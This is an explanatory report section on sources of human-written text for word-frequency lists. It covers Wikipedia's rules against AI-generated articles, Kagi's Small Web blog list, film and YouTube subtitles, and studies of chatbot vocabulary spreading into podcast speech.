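Wikipedia's volunteers set the rules for each language edition separately. In February 2026, almost two-thirds of voters on German Wikipedia chose to ban articles generated with language models, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. On English Wikipedia, a guideline of November 24, 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), ruled out using models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026, editors voted 40 to 2 to extend the ban to generating or rewriting any article content, according to Information Age's *wikipedia bans ai generated articles*. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, notes that the rules vary elsewhere.

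The English ban has two exceptions. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models lets editors accept a model's suggestions for improving their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. Editors may also use a model to translate articles from another edition. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* notes that both uses require human oversight. German Wikipedia also allows machine translation. For a linguist, a machine-translated article is AI text even if a fluent person has checked every sentence, so both editions would still contain some AI text even if every editor followed the rules.

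Editors enforce the rules mainly by checking sources. The Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how members of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group founded in 2023, work on the English edition. They look for odd wording or formatting, then check whether the cited source supports the sentence. An article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited German and French sources that were real but off the subject, and the French one was about a different creature. If a passage fails the check, volunteers look at its author's other recent edits, and they take cases they can't resolve to a public noticeboard.

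Administrators can delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. A high score from an AI detector is not enough. Since September 2026, the English edition's editing software has warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a chatbot.

Checking sources works because chatbots are bad at citing them. Wiki Education staff reviewed the 178 flagged articles and found invented sources in only 7 percent, but more than two-thirds of the articles contained claims that the cited source did not support. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), chief technology officer Sage Ross explains that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match a particular claim to a particular source.

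Editors are therefore best at removing AI text that is wrong. Wiki Education lets flagged text return to an article if the person who added it can show that the sources support every claim. This rule is sensible for an encyclopedia, but accurate AI text distorts a word count as much as inaccurate text does. As models get better at citing sources, this check will catch less of their writing.

Some of the sources Wikipedia cites also contain AI text. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 references on Wikipedia lead to French-language news sites that the magazine Next had identified as largely AI-generated. People may still have written the sentences that cite these sites, but a whitelist built from the sites Wikipedia cites would include 2,187 of them.

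### Using dated revisions

Wikipedia's page histories let a compiler use the version of an article from, say, October 2022 instead of the current one, which few other sources allow. The version's date is reliable, unlike the date on an ordinary web page, because Wikipedia's software stores each version when someone saves it. Huang and colleagues used the histories this way to get comparable versions for eight years.

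When administrators delete a page, its history disappears from public view. Someone who rebuilds the 2022 edition from today's histories will miss every article deleted since then, so a complete copy saved at the time is safer.

A compiler who needs newer language can instead trace individual passages. Tools such as WikiBlame search an article's history for the edit that added a given phrase, so the compiler can accept or reject text by edit or by editor. In a hypothetical article that had 800 words in October 2022, editors have since removed 100 of those words and added 300 new ones, 60 of which are AI text. Established editors, those already active in 2022, added 200 of the new words, 10 of which are AI text.

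| Text that the compiler keeps | Words | AI text | New human-written words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 version | 800 | 0% | 0 |
| The current version | 1,000 | 6.0% | 240 |
| Current text that was already there in 2022 | 700 | 0% | 0 |
| The same, plus additions by established editors | 900 | 1.1% | 190 |

Taking the 2022 version is better than keeping only the old parts of the current version, which gives less text of the same age and leaves some sentences broken. Tracing is useful when the compiler also accepts some of the new text. In this example, accepting only the additions by established editors keeps 79 percent of the new human writing and removes most of the AI text.

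It is unknown whether real editors behave like this. Wiki Education thinks longtime daily editors are unlikely to paste in chatbot text without checking it, but text that a chatbot wrote and an editor checked is still not human-written. The ten newspaper reporters whom Russell and colleagues followed show that experienced writers can change their habits quickly. The rule would also exclude everyone who joined after 2022, including many younger writers.

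The person who saved a passage may not have written it. Wiki Education found that Pangram had flagged a handful of students' drafts because the students had copied an AI-written section from an existing article to improve it. A simple search can also date an old paragraph too late if an editor moved it to another page or restored it after a vandal deleted it. Light revision by a model is even harder to filter out, because it may change a few words in every sentence and leave no separate passage to remove.

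The histories also contain old versions of the same articles, which can be used to measure a detector's false-positive rate. Brooks and colleagues had to compare different sets of articles, and worried that years of editing had made the older set more polished. They found that older articles with more edits tended to get slightly higher AI scores, so polishing may have raised the false-positive rate and lowered their estimate.

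### Small-language editions

Many editions had large amounts of machine-made text long before chatbots. Volunteers wrote programs (bots) that turned tables of data into short articles. The first bot, in 2002, used the American census. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), bots generated more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one person used them to produce more than a million in Egyptian Arabic. Brooks and colleagues mention millions more in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

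Bot-written articles mostly repeat a few sentence patterns with different names and numbers. They don't count as AI text, because no language model wrote them, but they can badly distort word counts. If a bot uses the same 20-word sentence in a million articles, it adds 20 million words and makes each word in the sentence look extremely common. Bot articles are easier to remove than chatbot text, because most of them usually come from a few accounts, which are listed in the page histories.

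In August 2020, a Reddit user showed that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia, more than 20,000 articles. Much of the text was English with altered spellings and with words swapped for entries in an online dictionary. A person wrote it, so an AI-text detector shouldn't flag it, and a 2022 date cutoff wouldn't remove it. But it doesn't represent Scots as its speakers write it. Volunteers have since corrected or deleted many of the articles, so a recent version may be better than an old one. The most reliable fix is to use the edit histories to exclude everything from the teenager's account.

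Greenlandic, an Inuit language, has roughly 50,000 speakers, and its Wikipedia edition had only about 1,500 articles. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the edition, concluded that non-speakers had written almost all of them, many with machine translation. He asked for the edition to close, and the Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions agreed in 2025. Removing one account, as for Scots, would not have helped, because hardly any of the editors spoke Greenlandic and there was no good version to restore.

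English Wikipedia requires an editor who saves a model's raw translation as a draft to label it for review by someone skilled in both languages. A small edition may have nobody to do that review. It may also receive the worst translations, because translation programs have less text to learn from in small languages. Some of that text comes from Wikipedia itself, so bad translations there can lead to more bad translations.

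Machine translation on Wikipedia does the most harm in languages with few other sources. Suppose it inflates a word's frequency in Wikipedia by 60 uses per million. Averaging Wikipedia with three accurate sources would reduce the error to 15 per million, and wordfreq's figure-skating method might discard Wikipedia's figure. But for Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, a wordfreq whitelist would have had only Wikipedia, so the whole error would remain, and excluding Wikipedia would leave no data at all.

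A compiler working on such a language should therefore pay speakers to read a random sample of articles before accepting the edition. Many editors state on their user pages which languages they speak and how well, so the compiler could accept only text by those who claim to be fluent, and have speakers check some of each editor's work. This might leave just a few hundred articles, but they would be better evidence about the language than a larger corpus written by people who don't know it.

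Machine translation also harms test datasets. Huang and colleagues replaced the reference translations in Flores, a set of Wikipedia sentences used to judge translation programs, with translations by GPT-4o-mini. They scored programs with BLEU, which measures how closely an output matches the reference. In French, Helsinki-NLP's program scored higher than Facebook's with the original references, 88.4 to 87.0. With the new references, Facebook's scored higher, 96.8 to 89.4. Because the experiment replaced every reference, it doesn't show how much a few machine translations would affect the scores.

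### The encyclopedic register

Even an edition that fluent people wrote entirely by hand would misrepresent how they use language. Encyclopedia articles seldom use "I" or "you" except in quotations. They rarely contain questions, commands or reported conversation, and editors remove jokes and opinions. Articles also contain far more dates, place names and official titles than most other writing.

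Wikipedia's topics are also skewed, because editors accept an article only if published sources have covered its subject. There is much more about footballers and battles than about cooking dinner or arguing with a landlord. Many people revise the same article towards a common style, so the result is a poor source for studying how individuals differ. Reweighting can't fix these problems if the compiler takes only articles.

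Wikipedia has some informal writing on its talk pages, where editors discuss changes to an article. They write in the first person, ask each other questions and get angry. English Wikipedia prohibits generative AI there too, according to Wiki Education, and editors normally sign and date their comments, so a compiler can apply a date cutoff or select by author. However, many comments are too short for an AI detector to classify, and most are about editing, so words such as "revert" and "citation" would appear much more often than in other conversations.

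## Lists of personal websites

Selecting sites by their links or domain endings excludes almost all personal websites. Poorly linked sites contain the most AI text as a group, but He, Govindan and colleagues found that few personal sites consist mostly of it. People who review small sites one at a time can list the human-written ones.

### Kagi's Small Web list

Kagi, which runs a subscription search engine, keeps such a list, called Small Web. It is a text file in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Kagi mixes recent posts from the listed sites into its search results and shows them at random on a separate website. The list had nearly 6,000 sites when it launched in September 2023. According to the blog post *Who isn’t on the Big Bad Web?*, it had 35,705 entries in May 2026, an average increase of about 930 a month.

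Kagi publishes the admission rules in the repository. The next table lists the main rules for blogs and the human writing each one excludes.

| Rule | Human writing that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Personal blogs only | Fan sites, club pages, reference sites |
| Must have an RSS feed | Sites that people build once and rarely update |
| English only | Everything in other languages |
| A post in the past 12 months | Abandoned blogs |
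| No advertisements or undisclosed affiliate links | Bloggers who use advertisements to pay for hosting |
| No newsletter pop-ups and no Substack sites | Many essayists and independent journalists |
| No automatically generated, AI-generated or spam content | None, if reviewers judge correctly |

Anyone can propose a site by adding its feed to the file. People who submit their own site must add at least two others that aren't theirs and aren't yet on the list. Anyone can also ask Kagi to remove a site, but must state which rule it breaks.

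Removal depends on somebody noticing a problem. Tethera, a user of Kagi's feedback forum, complained that the first post Small Web showed was from a marketing blog, praised Google's AI advertising and seemed to be AI-written. Tethera asked whether anyone rechecks sites after adding them. Kagi removed the blog and recommended the report function for future cases, but didn't mention regular checks. Tethera's evidence of AI writing was the post's em dashes and "it's X, not Y" phrasing, which people also use, so Kagi may remove some human-written blogs this way.

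### How well the rules select human writing

Kagi designed most of these rules to keep out commercial sites, not AI text, and the two goals sometimes conflict. He, Govindan and colleagues looked for advertising and newsletter tools on 10,070 sites that consisted mostly of AI text and 13,851 that didn't. Google's AdSense appeared on 16.9 percent of the AI sites and 12.1 percent of the others, so a ban on advertisements removes only a slightly larger share of the AI sites. Newsletter and audience-building tools, including Substack and Mailchimp, appeared on 2.3 percent of the AI sites and 7.1 percent of the others, apparently because people who want readers to come back tend to write their own text. Kagi bans only pop-ups and Substack, but this still probably removes more human writing than AI text, so a compiler who cares only about who wrote the text would do better without that ban.

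Some AI-written sites would also meet every Small Web rule except the ban on AI text. In their web sample, He, Govindan and colleagues found no clear financial motive behind 13.8 percent of the AI-written publishing sites. Many of these seemed to be hobby projects, such as single-author blogs about bird care, gemstones or the rules of board games. A volunteer could easily mistake one for the kind of site Small Web is meant to promote.

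Kagi is also less strict about AI than a linguist would be. In *Introducing SlopStop* (2025), it describes Small Web as a way of "whitelisting and amplifying verified human creators", but adds that it isn't against AI tools that enhance creativity. The rules for the list don't explain how anyone verifies that a person wrote a blog, whether bloggers may have a model revise their drafts, or how many AI posts would get a blog removed. For its search results, Kagi typically treats a site as "slop" only if more than 80 percent of its pages are AI-generated.

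### What the list recovers

Bloggers write in the first person, tell jokes, complain and swear. *Who isn't on the Big Bad Web?* found one post that is a long, insulting tirade against programmers who refuse to use the language Go. Few newspapers would print such a post, and Wikipedia's editors would delete it. A list of blogs can replace some of the informal writing that wordfreq would have lost with Twitter and Reddit, although a blog post is still planned text, not conversation.

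Kagi's list covers only a small share of personal websites, however. Common Crawl's link data includes about 90 million domains, based on the survey by Visokay and colleagues, in which the top tier of roughly 900 domains made up 0.001 percent of the total. If only one in a hundred domains were a personal site, Kagi's list would contain about 4 percent of those sites. This estimate is rough because many blogs share a domain such as blogspot.com.

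Minifeed, a blog directory that one person maintains by hand, has simpler rules. A blog must be in English, have a working feed, contain more than links and very short posts, and be human-written as far as the maintainer can tell. The rules don't exclude bloggers who have newsletters or advertisements. Merging several such directories might add fewer new sites than expected, because the directories copy from one another. Kagi, for example, built its original list partly from existing directories, including ooh.directory and indieblog.page.

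*HmBlogs* (2021), a corpus of Persian blogs, used a program to find sites. There was no public list of the blogs on Blogfa, a Persian blogging service, so the compilers downloaded the ones they knew about and followed the bloggers' links to other blogs. This gave them about 670,000 new addresses, almost 19 times the number of entries in Kagi's list. To find blogs they had missed, they searched Bing for nouns from a Persian lexical database, looking for up to ten blogs per noun.

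They did this before ChatGPT and didn't need to check who had written each blog. A compiler today could use the same method to find candidates and then audit them. The noun search would be especially useful, since it can find people whom no listed blogger knows.

### Who gets onto the list

The first blogs on Kagi's list came largely from programmers. Kagi names 18 sources for them. At least seven are discussions or directories from Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers, and three more are lists of engineering, data science or technology blogs.

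The way people submit sites probably preserves this bias. A volunteer has to find a blog's feed and edit a file on GitHub, which is easy for a programmer but unfamiliar to most other people. The rule about adding two other sites keeps people from only advertising themselves, but they will often choose blogs they already read, by people like them. The number of volunteers may also be small. *Kagi Small Web*, an ecosyste.ms page of statistics about the repository, showed 309 copies of it on GitHub in April 2025. Volunteers normally make a copy to propose a change, but some delete it afterwards, so there may have been more than 309 volunteers.

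The published descriptions of Small Web could also influence which blogs volunteers choose. In *Small Web Just Got Bigger*, Kagi writes that such sites usually exist for self-expression or community building, but the repository describes the listed blogs as "informational/educational by nature". A volunteer who followed the repository's description would add tutorials and pass over diaries, which are probably the most informal blogs.

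Weak evidence suggests that technology is heavily overrepresented. *Who isn’t on the Big Bad Web?* lists 18 posts that its author came across on Small Web, without choosing them systematically, and marks ten of them with a robot or a computer. *The Small Web is Tricky to Find* describes a developer's attempt to sort sites by topic for a browser extension whose users had asked for less technical material. He combined Kagi's list with blogs published with WordPress or Ghost, and looked for tags on each site. He found a much higher proportion of non-technical content in the WordPress and Ghost blogs than in Kagi's list, but he gives no figures and couldn't classify some of the sites.

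The list is certainly biased toward English, because Kagi accepts only blogs in English. Removing that rule would not be enough, because someone would also have to recruit volunteers who can read and judge blogs in each of the other languages.

### How to measure the bias

Nobody appears to have published a survey of the people on Kagi's list or an estimate of its contamination rate. Kagi sorts posts into 20 topics and shows the number of posts in each, which would give a quick idea of the subjects. But the website shows only posts from the past week, and readers can't learn anything about the authors from the counts.

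A proper test would compare 400 random sites from the list with two groups of 400 unlisted English-language personal sites drawn at random from a Common Crawl snapshot. The first group would meet Kagi's rules, ignoring the ban on AI text because AI text is what the test would measure. The second would break at least one of the remaining rules. Comparing the listed sites with the first group would show the effect of the volunteers' choices, and comparing the two unlisted groups would show the effect of the rules. A comparison with personal sites in general would mix the two effects.

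Two people would independently record the topics of a few posts from each site, along with anything the author states about their job, country and first language. Many bloggers state none of these details, so the two people should write "unknown" instead of guessing.

A detector would then check one random post per site from after ChatGPT's release and, where possible, one from before 2022. The old posts would show how often the detector wrongly flags this kind of writing. The detector also has to recognise posts written partly by a model, because bloggers may be more likely to get help with a post than to have a model write all of it. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model. Open Pangram flagged 94.2 percent of them and Binoculars only 34.1 percent, so Binoculars would be a poor choice here. Some bloggers could also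 write a few posts with a chatbot's help, to measure how often the detector catches such posts.

With 400 recent posts in each group, the test would almost certainly detect a difference between contamination rates of 3 and 10 percent, but probably not between 3 and 5 percent. He, Govindan and colleagues paid about $100 to check 1,320 pages with Pangram's commercial detector, or 7.6 cents a page. At that price, checking 2,400 posts would cost about $180. The coding would cost much more, since the two coders would need 400 hours in total if each spent ten minutes on each site.

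### Costs and upkeep

A compiler who wants to use the whole list would need to audit every site, not a sample. Checking 15 posts from each with Pangram's commercial detector would cost about $1.14 a site, or $41,000 for the list. A person spending five minutes on each site would need about 3,000 hours. Volunteers do much of this work for Kagi for free, but Kagi can't control how carefully they do it.

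Much of the list needs little attention after the first audit. In *The “small web” is bigger than you might think*, Boone describes downloading every feed on the list when it had about 32,000 entries. About 7,000 were unusable because the site was down, the feed was broken or its posts had no dates. Of the remaining 25,000 or so, only about 9,000 had at least one new post a month. A compiler could audit those 9,000 every year for about $10,000 and check the others only when they publish something.

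The main risk is that a blogger starts using AI after joining the list. He, Govindan and colleagues describe a site about employee benefits that kept the same author name and subjects. Its later posts look AI-written, and the median post length fell from 474 words to 373. A volunteer who had approved the site earlier would have had no obvious reason to check it again.

Feeds offer an easy way to spot blogs that may have switched to AI, because people who switch tend to publish faster. He, Govindan and colleagues counted the new pages that the Internet Archive saved from sites that appeared in Bing's search results and had been active before ChatGPT. The median site that was now mostly AI text had 2.3 times as many new pages after ChatGPT's release as before, while the median for the other sites was 0.7 times as many. A compiler could watch feeds for sudden increases in posts and run the detector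 on those blogs first.

The faster pace also makes each switch more damaging. Suppose all blogs once published equally often and 5 percent of them switch to AI. If their output changes by the same factors, those blogs will produce about 15 percent of all new posts.

When a blogger starts using a chatbot to write posts, a compiler can keep the earlier ones, which are human-written, and reject only the later ones. For the same reason, compilers shouldn't copy Kagi's rule requiring recent posts. A blog whose author stopped writing in 2019 contains no chatbot text, provided that the compiler uses a copy saved before anyone else could take over the address.

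### How much text the list provides

Boone counted 1,251 new posts on March 15 from the sites that published at least monthly, and found similar numbers for earlier days. If the average post has 500 words, which is a guess, these sites produce about 230 million words a year. Boone left out less active sites and feeds without dates, so the true total is somewhat higher.

That is enough text to estimate most word frequencies. The listed blogs publish as much text as the Brown Corpus contains in two days, and as much as the British National Corpus contains in a little over five months. A word that bloggers use once per million words would appear about 230 times in a year. However, a few people who post every day could strongly affect the counts of rare words, so the compiler should limit how much text each blog contributes.

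There is also enough text to correct for some of the bias towards technology. If only 2 percent of the posts were about food, they would still provide more than four million words a year, which the compiler could weight more heavily. This would work only to the extent that programmers who blog about cooking write like other people who blog about cooking.

The list is far too small to train a large language model, which takes trillions of words. At Boone's rate, the active sites publish about 460,000 posts a year, while an average Common Crawl snapshot contains 1.59 billion pages with enough text for Visokay and colleagues to analyse. Developers could still use the blogs as a small part of their training data, or as examples of informal human writing to test a detector.

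## Film and video subtitles

A narrow source can be more accurate than a larger and broader one if it resembles the target population. Psychologists have good evidence of this from film and television subtitles, whose word frequencies predict word recognition speed better than those from some larger text collections. Subtitles were also the only informal English source that wordfreq would have kept on a whitelist, so it matters whether people still write them.

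### Testing a word list on people

In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters, such as "table" or "tafle", and presses a button to show whether it is a word. People recognise common words faster than rare ones, so a word-frequency list that reflects what they have read and heard should predict their response times. This gives psychologists an independent measure of a list's accuracy, which Speer lacked for wordfreq.

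Brysbaert and New (2009), in *Moving beyond Kučera and Francis*, used response times from the English Lexicon Project, which tested people on more than 40,000 words. They left out names, abbreviations and words that more than a third of participants had rejected, which left 31,201. For each frequency list, they fitted the equation

time = a + b log(f + 1) + c [log(f + 1)]² + d × letters + e × syllables,

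where f is the word's frequency. The logarithm means that going from 10 uses to 100 counts about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The squared term allows for the fact that extra exposure hardly helps once a word is very common. The equation includes length because people take longer over long words. A list's score is the percentage of the variation in response times that the equation explains.

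Brysbaert and New first tested the effect of corpus size by using portions of the written part of the British National Corpus. Half a million words explained 48.7 percent of the variation, 16 million explained 56.4 percent, and all 88 million explained 56.1 percent. They concluded that beyond about 30 million words, the kind of language matters more than the amount.

### Film subtitles against larger corpora

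They then built a list, SUBTLEX-US, from subtitles downloaded from the OpenSubtitles website. After rejecting files with too many spelling errors, they had 51 million words from 8,388 American films and television episodes. The next table compares SUBTLEX-US's scores with those of four other corpora. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which young adults responded to 2,406 one-syllable words.

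| Corpus | Words | All words | One-syllable words | Separate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1 million | 57.7% | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| School textbooks | 17 million | 62.9% | 43.9% | 38.8% |
| British National Corpus, written part | 88 million | 60.3% | 41.2% | 34.8% |
| Usenet discussion groups | At least 130 million | 63.4% | 44.5% | 36.7% |
| SUBTLEX-US | 51 million | 62.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% |

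The differences in the column for all words look small partly because word length alone explains more than 30 percent of the variation.

SUBTLEX-US outperformed the larger British National Corpus on every measure, but British spelling and vocabulary put that corpus at a disadvantage with American participants. In *SUBTLEX-UK*, Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues found that subtitles from British television predicted British participants' response times better than either the British National Corpus or SUBTLEX-US.

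Subtitles and Usenet were more closely matched. For three-letter words, subtitles explained 51 percent of the variation and Usenet 38 percent. The two did equally well at six letters, but at 13 letters Usenet explained 39 percent and subtitles 30 percent, probably because scriptwriters avoid long words. A larger Usenet corpus, with 7.8 billion words, scored slightly lower than the one in the table.

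The biggest differences between the word lists show why subtitles did well. Compared with subtitles, "text", "Web" and "node" were too common in Usenet and "dad", "bye" and "hush" were too rare, while "yeah", "bike" and "thank" were too rare in the Brown Corpus.

Brysbaert and New also found that counting the films that contain a word works slightly better than counting its uses. "Creasy" and "measly" each occur 63 times in SUBTLEX-US, but "measly" appears in 59 films and "creasy" in only one, about a man called John Creasy. They therefore advise drawing 10 million words from 5,000 sources instead of 100. The same advice applies to whitelists, because a short list of large sites has the same weakness.

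### YouTube subtitles

Outside English, most film subtitles are translations. In one Spanish subtitle list, more than 92 percent of the material came from English and less than 3 percent was originally Spanish. In *Beyond Film Subtitles*, Nohejl, Hudi and colleagues (2024) used YouTube instead because they wanted subtitles in the language being spoken.

TUBELEX is a corpus of YouTube subtitles in five languages. Its compilers searched YouTube for the title of every Wikipedia article in each language. They kept videos whose uploader had added subtitles in the language of the audio, although for Chinese they also had to accept videos with no language label on the audio. From a sample of 120,000 videos per language, they removed duplicates and files with too much text in other languages. The corpus has between 163 and 171 million words for each of English, Japanese and Spanish, 35 million for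 Indonesian and 18 million for Chinese.

They tested it against lexical decision times, ratings of how familiar a word is, and ratings of how hard a word is to understand in a sentence. Only the familiarity test covered all five languages. The next table gives the correlation between each list's frequencies and the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Language | TUBELEX | Film subtitles (OpenSubtitles) | Wikipedia | wordfreq |
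|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Japanese | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

TUBELEX's advantage over film subtitles is largest in Japanese, while the two perform similarly in English and Spanish. For English lexical decision times, film subtitles did best, and wordfreq also did very slightly better than TUBELEX. Wikipedia did worse than TUBELEX in every test, even though its English edition is far larger.

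A simple equation using only TUBELEX frequencies predicted ratings of word difficulty in English and Japanese better than a system that prompted GPT-4. In English, wordfreq's frequencies predicted the ratings slightly better still. But in Spanish, the GPT-4 system was much better.

None of these tests included a list made only from a web crawl. The closest is wordfreq, but it includes film subtitles in all five languages, so its results don't show how well web text would perform alone.

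TUBELEX also has gaps in coverage. Nohejl and colleagues found enough material for Czech, which has about 10 million native speakers, but not for Pashto, which has 44 million. They collected subtitles without signing in to YouTube, so they have none from age-restricted videos, including some restricted for swearing. They also have no information about the speakers, so nobody can reweight the corpus by age or region.

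### What a good score leaves out

A list does well on these tests when it matches the language that people encounter in daily life. That language differs from written language, so sources that represent one well can misrepresent the other. Brysbaert and New put "strode", "clad" and "scant" among the outdated words whose frequency the Brown Corpus overestimates, but novelists still use them. In a film, nobody needs to say that a character strode across the room, because the audience can see it. Someone who used SUBTLEX-US to describe fiction would badly underestimate how often such words appear.

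The results also depend on who takes the test. The separate experiment in the first table included older adults, and the list from school textbooks predicted their response times slightly better than subtitles did (30.1 percent against 29.3 percent).

A good score is also weak evidence that the frequency of any one word is accurate. The score depends on thousands of words together, so large errors in a few of them hardly change it. If AI text made 50 of the 31,201 words look ten times as common as they are, the list would still predict response times almost as well. The test is therefore a poor way to detect AI contamination that inflates the counts of words like "delve".

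### Captions, translations and synthetic voices

SUBTLEX-US contains no chatbot text, because its newest films date from 2007. Anyone building a new subtitle corpus has to consider separately who spoke the words, who wrote them down and who translated them.

Automatic captions are the least serious problem. According to YouTube's *Use automatic captioning*, speech-recognition software captions videos in more than 60 languages, and YouTube publishes them automatically. When someone speaks without a script, the captions are still that person's words, apart from the software's mistakes. But the software makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects, and by default it replaces potentially offensive words with a blank, so a count based on these captions would miss much of people's swearing.

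A change in transcription software can also look like a change in the language. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube transcripts around May 2020. They suspected that YouTube had switched to software that transcribes such sounds. For their own study, they transcribed every recording with a single program, which has an error rate of about 5 percent.

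Machine translation is a bigger problem because a program produces the wording. It was common in subtitles well before chatbots. In the 2018 edition of the OpenSubtitles collection, uploaders had marked 4,999 of the 3.7 million files as machine-translated. *Detecting Machine-translated Subtitles in Large Parallel Corpora*, by Lison and Doğruöz, describes a classifier trained on these files and on 50,000 others with high user ratings. The classifier's most useful clues were untranslated words, the word "Google" at the start or end, and timings that exactly matched a subtitle in another language.

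They estimated that about 9 percent of the whole collection was machine-translated or similarly poor. But marked files also made up 9 percent of their training sample, and the way they converted the classifier's scores into probabilities could have carried that share over to the estimate. The true share may be quite different.

The same classifier would probably miss more machine translations today, because current programs rarely leave words untranslated. Matching timings are still a clue, but human translators often reuse timings too. *Quality and Comprehensibility of Interlingual Subtitles Produced by Humans or with Machines* (2026) reports tests in which subtitles from three automatic systems were still worse than human ones, so some machine translations should remain recognisable.

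The collection has grown by about 4 million files since 2018, to 7.7 million in 92 languages and language variants, according to *OpenSubtitles2024* (Tiedemann and Luo, 2026). Some of the new files may come from the AI translation service that OpenSubtitles sells. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 estimate for the new edition. Until someone does, a compiler should accept only subtitles in the film's original language, which also avoids the influence of English on translated dialogue.

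Subtitles that match the audio may still be transcribing a synthetic voice. Nohejl and colleagues had people check 300 moments in TUBELEX videos for each language. They heard synthesised speech in 3 percent of the English sample, 5 percent of the Spanish, 13 percent of the Indonesian, 14 percent of the Japanese and 34 percent of the Chinese. These percentages don't measure how much of the text is AI-written, because synthetic voices can read out human writing and people can read out a chatbot's script. Film actors may also be speaking AI-written lines, and there seems to be no estimate of how many film scripts now contain AI text.

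Podcasts are no longer reliably made by humans either. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) reports that a known maker of AI-generated podcasts has moved into sports, and Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) predicts more fake shows. It is hard to know how many there are, partly because companies have reasons to exaggerate. In Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026), the head of one AI podcast company suggests that some of its actions may have been for publicity.

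### Chatbot words in human speech

Some of the rise in "delve" may come from people who picked the word up from chatbots. This is hard to determine from written text, because a writer can paste in a word without having adopted it.

Prepared talks have a similar problem, because a speaker who practises from notes may be reading out a chatbot's wording. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied more than 1,000 machine-learning conference presentations and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both the talks and paper abstracts.

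Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. The transcripts contain about 22 million words. Of the 34 words they associated with language models, 20 occurred in the podcasts. On average, these 20 became roughly 23 percent more common, while 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", became about 3 percent more common, an increase that could be due to chance.

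The results for individual words are less consistent. "Surpass" more than doubled and "align" rose by 37 percent, but "realm" fell by 18 percent and "crucial" by 25 percent. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, from about 30 uses to 50, but with so few uses the increase was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues point out that "align" may have risen because people were discussing the alignment of AI with human values.

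The mix of shows is another possible cause. Each show supplied equal numbers of episodes, but the episodes differed in length, so Lex Fridman's podcast made up about 21 percent of the earlier words and 31 percent of the later ones. If his guests already used "surpass" more than other people did, the word's frequency would have risen without anyone changing how they spoke.

Yakura and colleagues had far more data. The latest version of their study covers podcasts up to April 2026. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers and several exchanges. They also trained a classifier to recognise unscripted speech, using people's ratings of fillers, repetitions, corrections and hesitations. These steps left 824,634 episodes.

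To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, the researchers used a method called synthetic control. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, left out close synonyms of "delve", and combined the rest in the proportions that best reproduced the monthly use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. They then used the same combination to predict its use after the release. The next table shows how far the actual share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below the prediction.

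| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Six months to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | – |

The 95 percent interval for the 44 percent increase is 22 to 63 percent. The pattern extends beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly declined. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had been released then, and found almost no change. This makes it unlikely that the increases simply continued an older trend.

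The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. They had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed the chatbot's word choices.

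Chatbots can therefore change which words people choose, at least for a few minutes and for words they already know. Together with the timing of the rise, this is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT influenced how podcasters speak, but it doesn't show how each speaker picked up the words. Some may have got "delve" from a chatbot, and others from colleagues or from articles that a chatbot had edited.

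### Using speech to correct counts of written words

If nobody can paste words into an unscripted conversation, changes there provide an estimate of how people's own usage has changed. A compiler could use this to improve an estimate of contamination in writing. Let F be a word's frequency in human writing before chatbots, r the factor by which its use in speech has changed since, M its frequency in AI text, and W its frequency in a current collection. If human writing has changed by the same factor as speech, then

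W = (1 − k)rF + kM, and therefore k = (W − rF) / (M − rF).

In the earlier invented example of an overused word, F was 11 uses per million, M was 60 and the broad web sample had 22.8. The contamination rate is 24 percent if people's own usage hasn't changed (r = 1), but only 16 percent if people now use the word 44 percent more (r = 1.44).

Comparing writing with speech can also help explain why a word became more common. "Emphasize" rose by 43 percent in English news but fell by 4 percent in Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, a change small enough to be chance. This suggests that the rise in news came from AI text rather than reporters' own usage, but the evidence is weak because podcast guests are not newspaper reporters. The evidence is stronger for "delve", which rose sixteenfold in scholarly writing, so much more than in speech that writers adopting the word is unlikely to explain the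 whole rise.

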